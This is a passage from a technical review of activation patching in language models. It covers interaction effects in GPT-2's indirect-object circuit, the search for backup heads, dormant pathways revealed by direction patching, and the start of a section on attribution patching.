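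Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect of its own. But if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, rankings by single ablations will systematically underrate the components that carry the more redundant information.

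A component can also matter to an intermediate step without affecting the output. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An earlier study had traced how the model continues numbered lists, and the circuit it found contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found a chain that the ranking by effect on the output had missed: features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

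### The interaction inside a patching effect

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues) puts these problems into one equation. It compares four runs for each component: the clean run, the corrupted run, the clean run with the component's corrupted activation (noised), and the corrupted run with its clean activation (denoised). With *Y* for the logit difference in each run, it defines the natural indirect effect (NIE), the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the interaction effect (INT) as

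$$\text{NIE} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Adding the last two lines gives the first:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

So noising measures the NIE and denoising measures the PIE, both before any normalisation. In the first worked example, the logit difference was 4 on the clean run, −2 on the corrupted run, 1 after denoising the head and 3 after noising it. The head's NIE is 4 − 3 = 1, its PIE is 1 − (−2) = 3, and its INT is 4 − 1 − 3 + (−2) = −2. Restoring the head raises the logit difference by 3 when everything else is corrupted, but corrupting it lowers the logit difference by only 1 when everything else is clean, because the rest of the model can already produce part of the head's effect.

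A positive INT means the head has a larger effect when the rest of the model is in its clean state. The AND and OR circuits are the extreme cases, with an INT of +1 for an input to an AND and −1 for an input to an OR.

Authors use these names differently. Pearl's natural indirect effect is what this paper calls the PIE. Giving aspirin to patients who go without the drug corresponds to putting a clean activation into a corrupted run. The paper follows a later convention from epidemiology, in which "natural" refers to the effect with the treatment present. To compare two studies, a reader therefore has to check which runs each one subtracted.

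Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries information past every component. Patching a head changes what that head adds to the stream, but the rest of the stream, including what the other heads in its layer add, still comes from the original prompt, so later layers respond to a mix of patched and original activations.

### Which heads each ranking misses

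*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calculated all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the original's sentence structure but used three unrelated names. The table shows ten of the 144 heads, where rank 1 is the most helpful and rank 144 is the most harmful.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
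| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
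| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Putting the clean activation of head 9.9 into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head does. Replacing that activation in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The second effect minus the first is the interaction, −2.281, which moves the head from first place to twelfth.

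The distortion is worse for head 9.6. Its interaction is larger than its PIE, so noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473. Although it is one of the heads that write the answer, it ranks third from the bottom by signed value, next to the negative name movers. Sorting by absolute size would move it up to ninth, but its sign would still make it look like a head that harms the task. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers also drop, from ranks 4–12 by PIE to ranks 15–128 by NIE.

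Ranking by PIE misses a different part of the circuit: the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. These heads find the repeated name and pass its position to later heads, which use it to pick out Mary. Restoring any one of them has almost no effect because the corrupted prompt doesn't mention Mary. All nine heads rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 does by PIE, in 19th place. Zhang and Nanda's denoising sweep from prompts with unrelated names missed the same heads.

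Neither list of 26 therefore matches the published circuit, and combining them would recover more of it than either alone. The PIE also varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompts exceeded its average size, so the ranking on any single prompt could look quite different from the ranking by averages.

### When interactions are large

The paper proves that the interaction has a simple form. Let δ*M* be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, let δ*B* be the same difference for everything that bypasses it, and let Ψ be the function that the later layers compute, from the residual stream to the logit difference. Then

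$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where *H̄* is the average curvature of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives) over the region between the four runs. If *K* is the sharpest curvature anywhere in that region, then

$$|\text{INT}| \le K\,\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|$$

The interaction is no larger than the product of the change in the component, the change in everything else, and the curvature of the later layers. If any of the three is zero, so is the interaction.

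As a simple example, suppose the residual stream is a single number *z* and the later layers compute Ψ(*z*) = 10*z* − *z*², which rises more and more slowly up to *z* = 5. The corrupted value of *z* is 0, the component's clean activation adds 1, and the rest of the clean stream adds 2. Denoising the component gives Ψ(1) − Ψ(0) = 9, while noising it gives Ψ(3) − Ψ(2) = 21 − 16 = 5. The INT is 5 − 9 = −4, which equals the second derivative (−2) times the two changes (1 and 2). The interaction is negative because Ψ flattens as *z* increases over this range, and it would be positive if Ψ got steeper.

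Measurements on six IOI heads fit the theory. As a head's patched activation moved gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, becoming more negative for name mover 9.9 and more positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

The theory also predicts that noising and denoising rank heads similarly when the two prompts are close together. The table gives the rank correlation between average NIE and average PIE across all heads in a model.

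| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (one word changes between singular and plural) | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year (the starting year's last two digits become 01) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
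| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlations are lowest in the larger models. They cover every head, including the many with effects near zero, whose order is largely arbitrary. Including those heads probably makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is among the heads a researcher would study, although the rankings disagree even about the top heads, as the IOI heads above show.

High agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is complete, however. With swapped names, noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Both prompts in a swap contain a repeated name, so the repetition cancels out. If the names trade places throughout the sentence, the repeated name's position cancels out too. A head that responds only to these features has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so its δ*M* is close to zero, and its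 effect and interaction both disappear. Zhang and Nanda did detect 5.5 with a swap, but they changed only the second "John", which moves the repeated name from one position to the other. Using unrelated names reveals the induction heads but produces a large gap between the two rankings.

Tests on artificial networks can miss the problem. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr, because the right answer is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. A method that scores perfectly on these networks could therefore still misrank the heads of GPT-2.

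### Why single effects don't add up

Researchers usually rank components one at a time and then remove or keep the top ones as a group. The effect of the group equals the sum of the single effects only if the components don't interact with each other. For two components A and B, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* defines the cross-interaction as

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{NIE}(\{A,B\}) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

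This is the amount by which the effect of A changes once B is gone, and the other way round. If A and B can replace each other, xINT is positive, because each matters more in the other's absence. If B only processes what A supplies, it is negative. (The signs are the reverse of those for INT, which compares a clean surrounding with a corrupted one.)

The early MLP layers of GPT-2 small show both dependence and redundancy on the later-year task. Ablating the second MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. An earlier study described these layers as a chain, in which each relies on most of those before it. In a pure chain, ablating any two layers together would lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects, so the second and third layers must partly duplicate each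 other's work.

Larger groups also have interactions among every set of three or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, and scores for single heads contain no information about their interactions.

Replacing the activations of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads lowered it less than replacing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. The heads outside the circuit explain this discrepancy. Replacing them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced. So they helped the model in the first case and pushed it towards the wrong name in the second. A sweep over single heads would show that the outside heads have a modest positive effect, but not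 that this effect can reverse.

The sign of a single head's effect can also flip when other heads are removed. Negative name mover 10.7 has an NIE of −1.25 in the intact model, −0.62 without S-inhibition head 8.6, and +0.27 without the three name movers. Removing the name movers also changes the NIE of backup head 11.2 from −0.36 to +0.24. It is therefore accurate to call either head harmful only while the rest of the circuit is working.

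The cross-interactions also point to different backups than INT does. Negative INT had suggested that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) were stand-ins for them, but these heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2, whose INT is close to zero, behaved much more like a stand-in, with an effect that rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent.

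### Searching for backups

Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out groups of heads. This worked because they already knew what the name movers did and could remove all of them together. Without such a hypothesis, a researcher would have to search a number of groups that grows exponentially with the number of heads. Even with a hypothesis, a researcher can miss important combinations. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same job, their circuit and the full model responded alike. A step-by-step search for the worst case then found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

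Conditional co-ablation makes the search more systematic. The researcher supplies a set *S* of known components, and the method scores every other component *u* by how much its effect grows when *S* is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ absent}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present})$$

Here 𝓔 is the squared change in the model's logits, weighted by each token's probability, so the method can be used without the correct answer. Without the subtraction, a head that is always important would rank high even if it weren't a backup.

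*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score taken from the intact model alone can be sure to find a backup. The proof uses a model whose output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,\right] w$$

where *q* is 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are gone, *a* is the backup's activation, and *w* is the push towards the answer. While *q* is 1, the backup's activation is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup then changes nothing, and the gradient is zero too, exactly as for a component that plays no part in the task. When *q* is 0, the backup supplies the whole answer.

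On the IOI task, with the name movers as the known set, the method separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single-head ablation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads and six of the top 20 were documented backups.

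Two controls support the result. The researchers searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused when removed. With these trios as the known set, the AUC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. They also removed the name movers while holding the eight top-scoring heads at their earlier outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the documented backups were held and an average of 0.27 when eight random heads were held, although the random results varied widely.

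A score that required no intervention was almost as good at finding the backups. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. Correlational saliency can evidently identify the backup heads here, but it can't show that they take over when the name movers fail.

Computing the score takes only about twice as many runs as an ordinary sweep, or six minutes for the 1,024 heads of an eight-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The evidence is weaker beyond the IOI backups. The score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 further tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit always helped more than adding random heads, but it helped more than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

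The method also depends on its starting set. If two components overdetermine the behaviour in Mueller's sense, a first sweep will miss both, and the researcher will have no reason to include either in *S*. For such cases Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, switching components off where they are active and on where they aren't. Activating either of two redundant components alone can produce the behaviour, even though removing it has no effect.

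### Reporting interactions instead of removing them

Subtracting the interaction leaves the PIE, and ranking by the PIE drops nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* recommends reporting the interaction alongside the effect, as epidemiologists do. For example, one study of young adults and people in early middle age found that drinking alcohol was associated with more *Helicobacter pylori* infections in the younger group and fewer in the older. An average over both groups would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful finding.

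For patching, this takes one noised and one denoised run per component, plus the clean and corrupted runs that all components share. GPT-2 small therefore needs 288 patched runs per prompt pair instead of 144. A small interaction suggests that the component has about the same effect in the clean and corrupted runs. A large negative interaction is a reason to look for other components that can do the same job, and a large positive one is a reason to look for components that the effect depends on.

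The sign of INT alone doesn't identify the relationship. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but removing an S-inhibition head makes an induction head less helpful and a negative name mover less harmful. Telling these cases apart required pairwise tests. The groups in the IOI circuit were also unusually easy to interpret, because earlier work had established what each one does and the heads within a group mostly behave alike. If a model spreads a function over many components with mixed roles, a single interaction value would combine several relationships, and a researcher would have no labels to check it against.

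## Can a patch give the right answer through a route the model does not normally use?

A patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Most of the evidence for this comes from patching a direction inside an activation, which changes one combination of its numbers and leaves the rest alone. Rankings of heads and layers usually come from replacing a component's whole activation, and the evidence mostly suggests that these patches don't have this problem. The two kinds of patching are easy to confuse because researchers often patch directions inside a top-ranked component to learn what information it carries.

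### Patching a direction

A model can spread one piece of information, such as which name comes first in a sentence, over many neurons that also do other jobs. No single neuron then carries it, but a direction might. If *h* is the activation in the current run, *h′* is the activation from the other run and *v* is a direction of length 1, direction patching computes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \left(v^\top h' - v^\top h\right) v$$

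The patch replaces the activation's component along *v* with the component from the other run and leaves everything orthogonal to *v* unchanged.

Nobody knows the right direction in advance, so researchers often learn it with distributed alignment search (DAS). They choose a variable, such as the order of the names, and work out how the model should answer if only that variable changed. With the model's weights fixed, gradient descent then adjusts the direction so that patching along it produces those answers as often as possible. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that DAS uses only the model's predictions and assumes nothing about its internal computation. A direction that works by an unusual route can therefore score as well as one the model normally uses.

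### How a dormant pathway works

For a direction patch to change the output, the two prompts must have different activations along *v*, and later parts of the model must respond to changes along *v*. Makelov and colleagues showed that *v* can get these two properties from two unrelated directions:

- A **disconnected** direction varies with the input, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
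- A **dormant** direction could change the output, but it has almost the same value on every ordinary input.

Patching along either one alone does nothing. The trouble comes from patching along an equal mix of the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The two prompts differ along *v* only because of its disconnected part. But the patch moves the activation along the whole of *v*, including the dormant part. In an MLP layer with output matrix *W*, the layer's output changes by

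$$\frac{1}{2}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}}^\top h' - v_{\text{disconnected}}^\top h\right) W v_{\text{dormant}}$$

So the difference along the disconnected direction sets the size of the change, and the dormant direction determines what the change does.

A network with three hidden units is a numerical example. For an input *x*, the hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times unit 1, plus 2 times unit 2, plus 1 times unit 3, which equals *x*. Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 carries the input to the output. The table shows the result of running the network on *x* = 1 and patching from a run on *x* = 5.

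| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| An equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the mix gives exactly the output the network gives for an input of 5, even though unit 3 still holds 1. The other 4 comes from unit 2, which is 0 on every ordinary input. Replacing all three units leaves unit 2 at 0, because it is 0 in both runs.

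MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions, which the output matrix reduces to 768. Changes along at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant pathway in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, which use the position signal from those heads. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". The table shows how far the logit difference fell, as a percentage of its original value. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

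| Place patched (final token) | Whole activation | Direction found by DAS | Same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the learned direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (No direction there is disconnected from everything that follows, so the patch in the last column removes only the part that the three name movers' queries can't read.) Two further checks suggest that the model normally uses the residual-stream direction. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers'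 attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what a layer has learned. Makelov and colleagues expect to find one in any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

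Dormant pathways may also explain why causal tracing failed to predict where Hase and colleagues could edit a fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does almost the same thing as an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

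### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the main IOI measurements in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* but rejected the word "illusion". The group includes developers of DAS.

They object that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that nobody considers illusory. In the three-unit network, unit 3 plainly carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because raising unit 3 by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The patch loses 80% of its effect, so unit 3 fails the test.

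The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it, as the original code does, would make the loss even larger. With the rescaled vector, however, the formula gives the full output of 5. The illusory mix of units 1 and 2 also gives 5 after the same steps, since both directions reduce to the same vector. So the example shows that the test can pass bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

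Their broader argument does not depend on the example. Inputs move activations along some directions, later layers respond to others, and training does not force the two sets to match. A direction the model uses can therefore have a disconnected part, and so can the change made by an ordinary patch. On this view, a well-supported case of a dormant pathway would reveal hidden causal structure in the network.

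Wu and colleagues also consider the IOI evidence weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the sentences right, so they think DAS failed to find anything there. They add that the logit difference can halve with no change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the probabilities of the two names are rarely that close in these sentences. The average logit difference is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is a shift of roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is large for one component, because three such shifts would reverse the answer.

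A result in the reply by Wu and colleagues suggests that a search for a direction has not necessarily failed when patching that direction changes few answers. They ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 and found that no single head could change the answer, not even S-inhibition head 8.6, one of the most important heads in the IOI circuit. Directions covering heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it less than 20% of the time. Yet when they patched the layer's heads as a group, leaving out these two heads weakened the result the most.

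They make a stronger point about a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on new facts. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a use of DAS, but in making it they also accept that a trained direction can change an answer without locating a fact.

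Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, which patching the whole layer would miss. They find this unlikely because it would have to happen in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and because random weights give the same result. The disagreement doesn't affect a ranking by whole-component effects, because the layer's actual output does not push the model towards the wrong name when only the order of the names changes, even if patching a direction inside the layer can.

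### When do unnatural activations matter?

Interventions often create activations that the model never produces on ordinary inputs, and dormant pathways are one result. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a model whose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured such departures in practice for DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of input.

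Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. For example, if a later layer responds only to whether a value is positive or negative, an unusually large positive value changes nothing. Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. They built a small network in which three units add up to a score, and any score above zero means class A. The table shows the effect of adding the mean difference between the classes to two inputs from class B.

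| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the network's answer from class B to class A, so someone who looked only at the answers would count both as successes. The first patch works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The second works through unit 1, which the network also uses for some real members of class A.

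A hidden pathway can also have effects that the tested prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third possible answer and a signal from the context. At a strength of 0.8, the signal doesn't change the unpatched network's answers, but it switches the answer for the first patched input from class A to the third answer.

A departure matters if a researcher claims that the model normally uses a direction, but not if the claim is only that the direction can control the answer. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding to DAS a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They note that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the departures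 are smaller.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" in the other.

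Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max\left(0,\; u^\top x - b\right)$$

where *x* is the input to a later MLP layer, *u* is a chosen direction, and the threshold *b* is higher than anything the benchmark prompts produce. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. A patch that pushes the activation past the threshold switches the unit on. Liu and Chen could also turn the planted pathways off and repeat a successful patch. If it then failed, it had worked through a planted pathway.

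They ran 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream at single token positions, some replacing the whole vector and others changing it along a direction. They then tested whether various scores could pick out the successes that relied on a planted pathway. One score is the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one. Another, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, records the range of every MLP neuron downstream of the patch on natural prompts with the same answer, forces each neuron to stay within that range, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. A variant first moves the downstream activity towards similar natural activity, which can also detect unusual combinations of neurons. The table gives AUCs across the models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

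| Type of planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Downstream range test | Variant for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes single units out of their usual range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Keeps every unit in range, but in an unusual combination | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance from natural activations scored below chance in every model (0.21–0.46). Patches that worked through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A researcher who checks only that a patched activation looks natural could therefore trust patches that work through a planted pathway.

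The downstream test works well when individual units leave their usual range, but it is designed to detect this, so the high scores partly reflect its design. It is unreliable when every unit stays in range. The variant helps in the Pythia models, where it scored 0.73–0.85, but it was close to chance on the gender task in GPT-2 and Qwen.

DAS also tended to find the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the gender task with detectable pathways in place, more than half of the logit difference came from those pathways in 81–100% of its successes. In GPT-2, penalising unusual downstream activity reduced the share of such successes from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

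Results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, out-of-range activity supplied more than the model's typical logit difference in at most 0.8% of successful interventions of any standard type. For patches that replaced the whole vector, the figure was 0.0% in all four models.

Liu and Chen then made the search harder by barring DAS from the direction it had found before and from the directions along which natural activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times with one main direction barred, and none of these successes showed heavy dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task showed heavy dependence with one direction barred (49 of 154) or four (47 of 155), but only 2 of 55 did with 32 barred. The heavily dependent successes are candidates rather than confirmed cases, because nobody can switch off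 an unplanted pathway, and the clamping itself may affect later layers.

The low figures don't rule out every kind of hidden route. On planted pathways, the same cut-off caught 80–94% of the detectable successes but at most 2.6% of those that kept every unit in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it doesn't directly control routes through attention.

### How can a part have a larger effect than the whole?

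Patching a DAS direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. In the IOI results, for example, the residual-stream direction scored 140.7% and the whole residual stream 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this gap has a simpler explanation than the direction isolating the information more cleanly.

Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let *w* be the gradient, which shows how the output responds to small changes in the activation. To a first approximation, the effects of patching the whole activation and of patching along a direction *d* are

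$$\text{whole} = w^\top \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{direction} = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

If perpendicular directions together span the whole activation, their effects add up to the effect of patching all of it. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction. In the table, the activation has two numbers and the input changes only the first, so Δ = (1, 0).

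| What the patch replaces | Output responds to both numbers, *w* = (1, 1) | Output responds only to the second, *w* = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 1 | 0 |
| Direction of Δ | 1 | 0 |
| Direction halfway between Δ and *w* | 1.207 | 0.5 |
| Direction at right angles to the halfway one | −0.207 | −0.5 |

Everything the input changes lies along Δ, but patching the halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the second number, which the input never changes. The right-hand column shows a dormant pathway. The input changes only the first number and the output depends only on the second, so patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching the halfway direction does.

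DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so it rewards directions that exceed the whole effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first used the last layer's output at the final token, where replacing the whole vector must give a normalised effect of exactly 1. DAS exceeded 1 in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where any single direction could, with a median between 1.64 and 3.00 depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a loss that targeted an effect of 1 removed nearly all of this excess, leaving the results a median of 3% away from 1.

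The same pattern appeared at earlier layers of six models with up to one billion parameters. Patching the direction learned by DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Training DAS to match the whole activation's effect at each place brought its effects close to that target. Even without training, a direction halfway between the average change and the average gradient had 2.11 times the effect of the whole activation, while the average change alone had 0.88 times that effect and the average gradient alone had 0.93 times. A direction can therefore exceed the whole activation's effect without training, but the usual training objective favours directions that do.

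In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a movie review containing the word "cherished". At layer 10, replacing the whole activation at that word gave a normalised effect of about 0.1, and patching the DAS direction gave 0.86. With the attention weights in later layers frozen, the DAS effect fell to 0.09. Patching the direction had worked mainly by increasing attention from the last word of the prompt to "cherished".

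DAS changed the output at 4,300 places where replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04. Freezing attention removed about 75% of their total.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. A researcher would report the ratio of the two effects and, if the learned direction has the larger one, would not count the excess as extra evidence that the model uses that place. If only the learned direction has an effect, that effect is not evidence that the model uses the place. They also recommend freezing attention to see whether the effect runs through it.

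The reference measures the size of an effect, which doesn't show whether a direction is the right one. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The reference isn't always a clean baseline either. In Pythia-410m, replacing whole activations at the adjective and verb of a review gave a normalised effect of about 1.2 at two layers, which is larger than the effect of switching the entire prompt. The patched run mixed states from two sentences, as happens whenever a patch covers only part of a layer.

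### Ranking components and ranking directions

Ranking components by the strongest direction DAS can find in each would make the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small look like an important part of the IOI mechanism, while ranking them by the effect of patching the whole activation would not. The DAS ranking would also depend on the training objective, because DAS can inflate some components' effects much more than others'. Directions are more useful after the ranking, for studying what information a high-ranking component carries, with their effects compared to the effect of patching its whole activation.

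Patching a whole component does not activate dormant pathways inside it, because all the patched values come from the same real run. If a direction inside the component has the same value on both prompts, the patch leaves it unchanged. But the patched run still mixes two prompts, which can put later components into unusual states. Liu and Chen's 0.0% for whole-vector patches is encouraging, but they patched the residual stream rather than single heads, and their test would have missed nearly all routes that keep every neuron within its normal range.

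## Does the ranking survive when gradients replace actual patches?

The components with the largest effects usually stay near the top when researchers estimate patching effects from gradients, but the order of the others often changes. Researchers use this estimate, called attribution patching, because it is faster than exact patching. Exact patching takes one run per component and prompt pair, which is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the model also has 32,491 connections between components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). A 70-billion-parameter model reading 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

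### One gradient for every component

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as a straight line over the short distance that a patch covers. If everything else in the corrupted run stays fixed, the logit difference is a function of one component's activation *a*. A first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupted activation then gives

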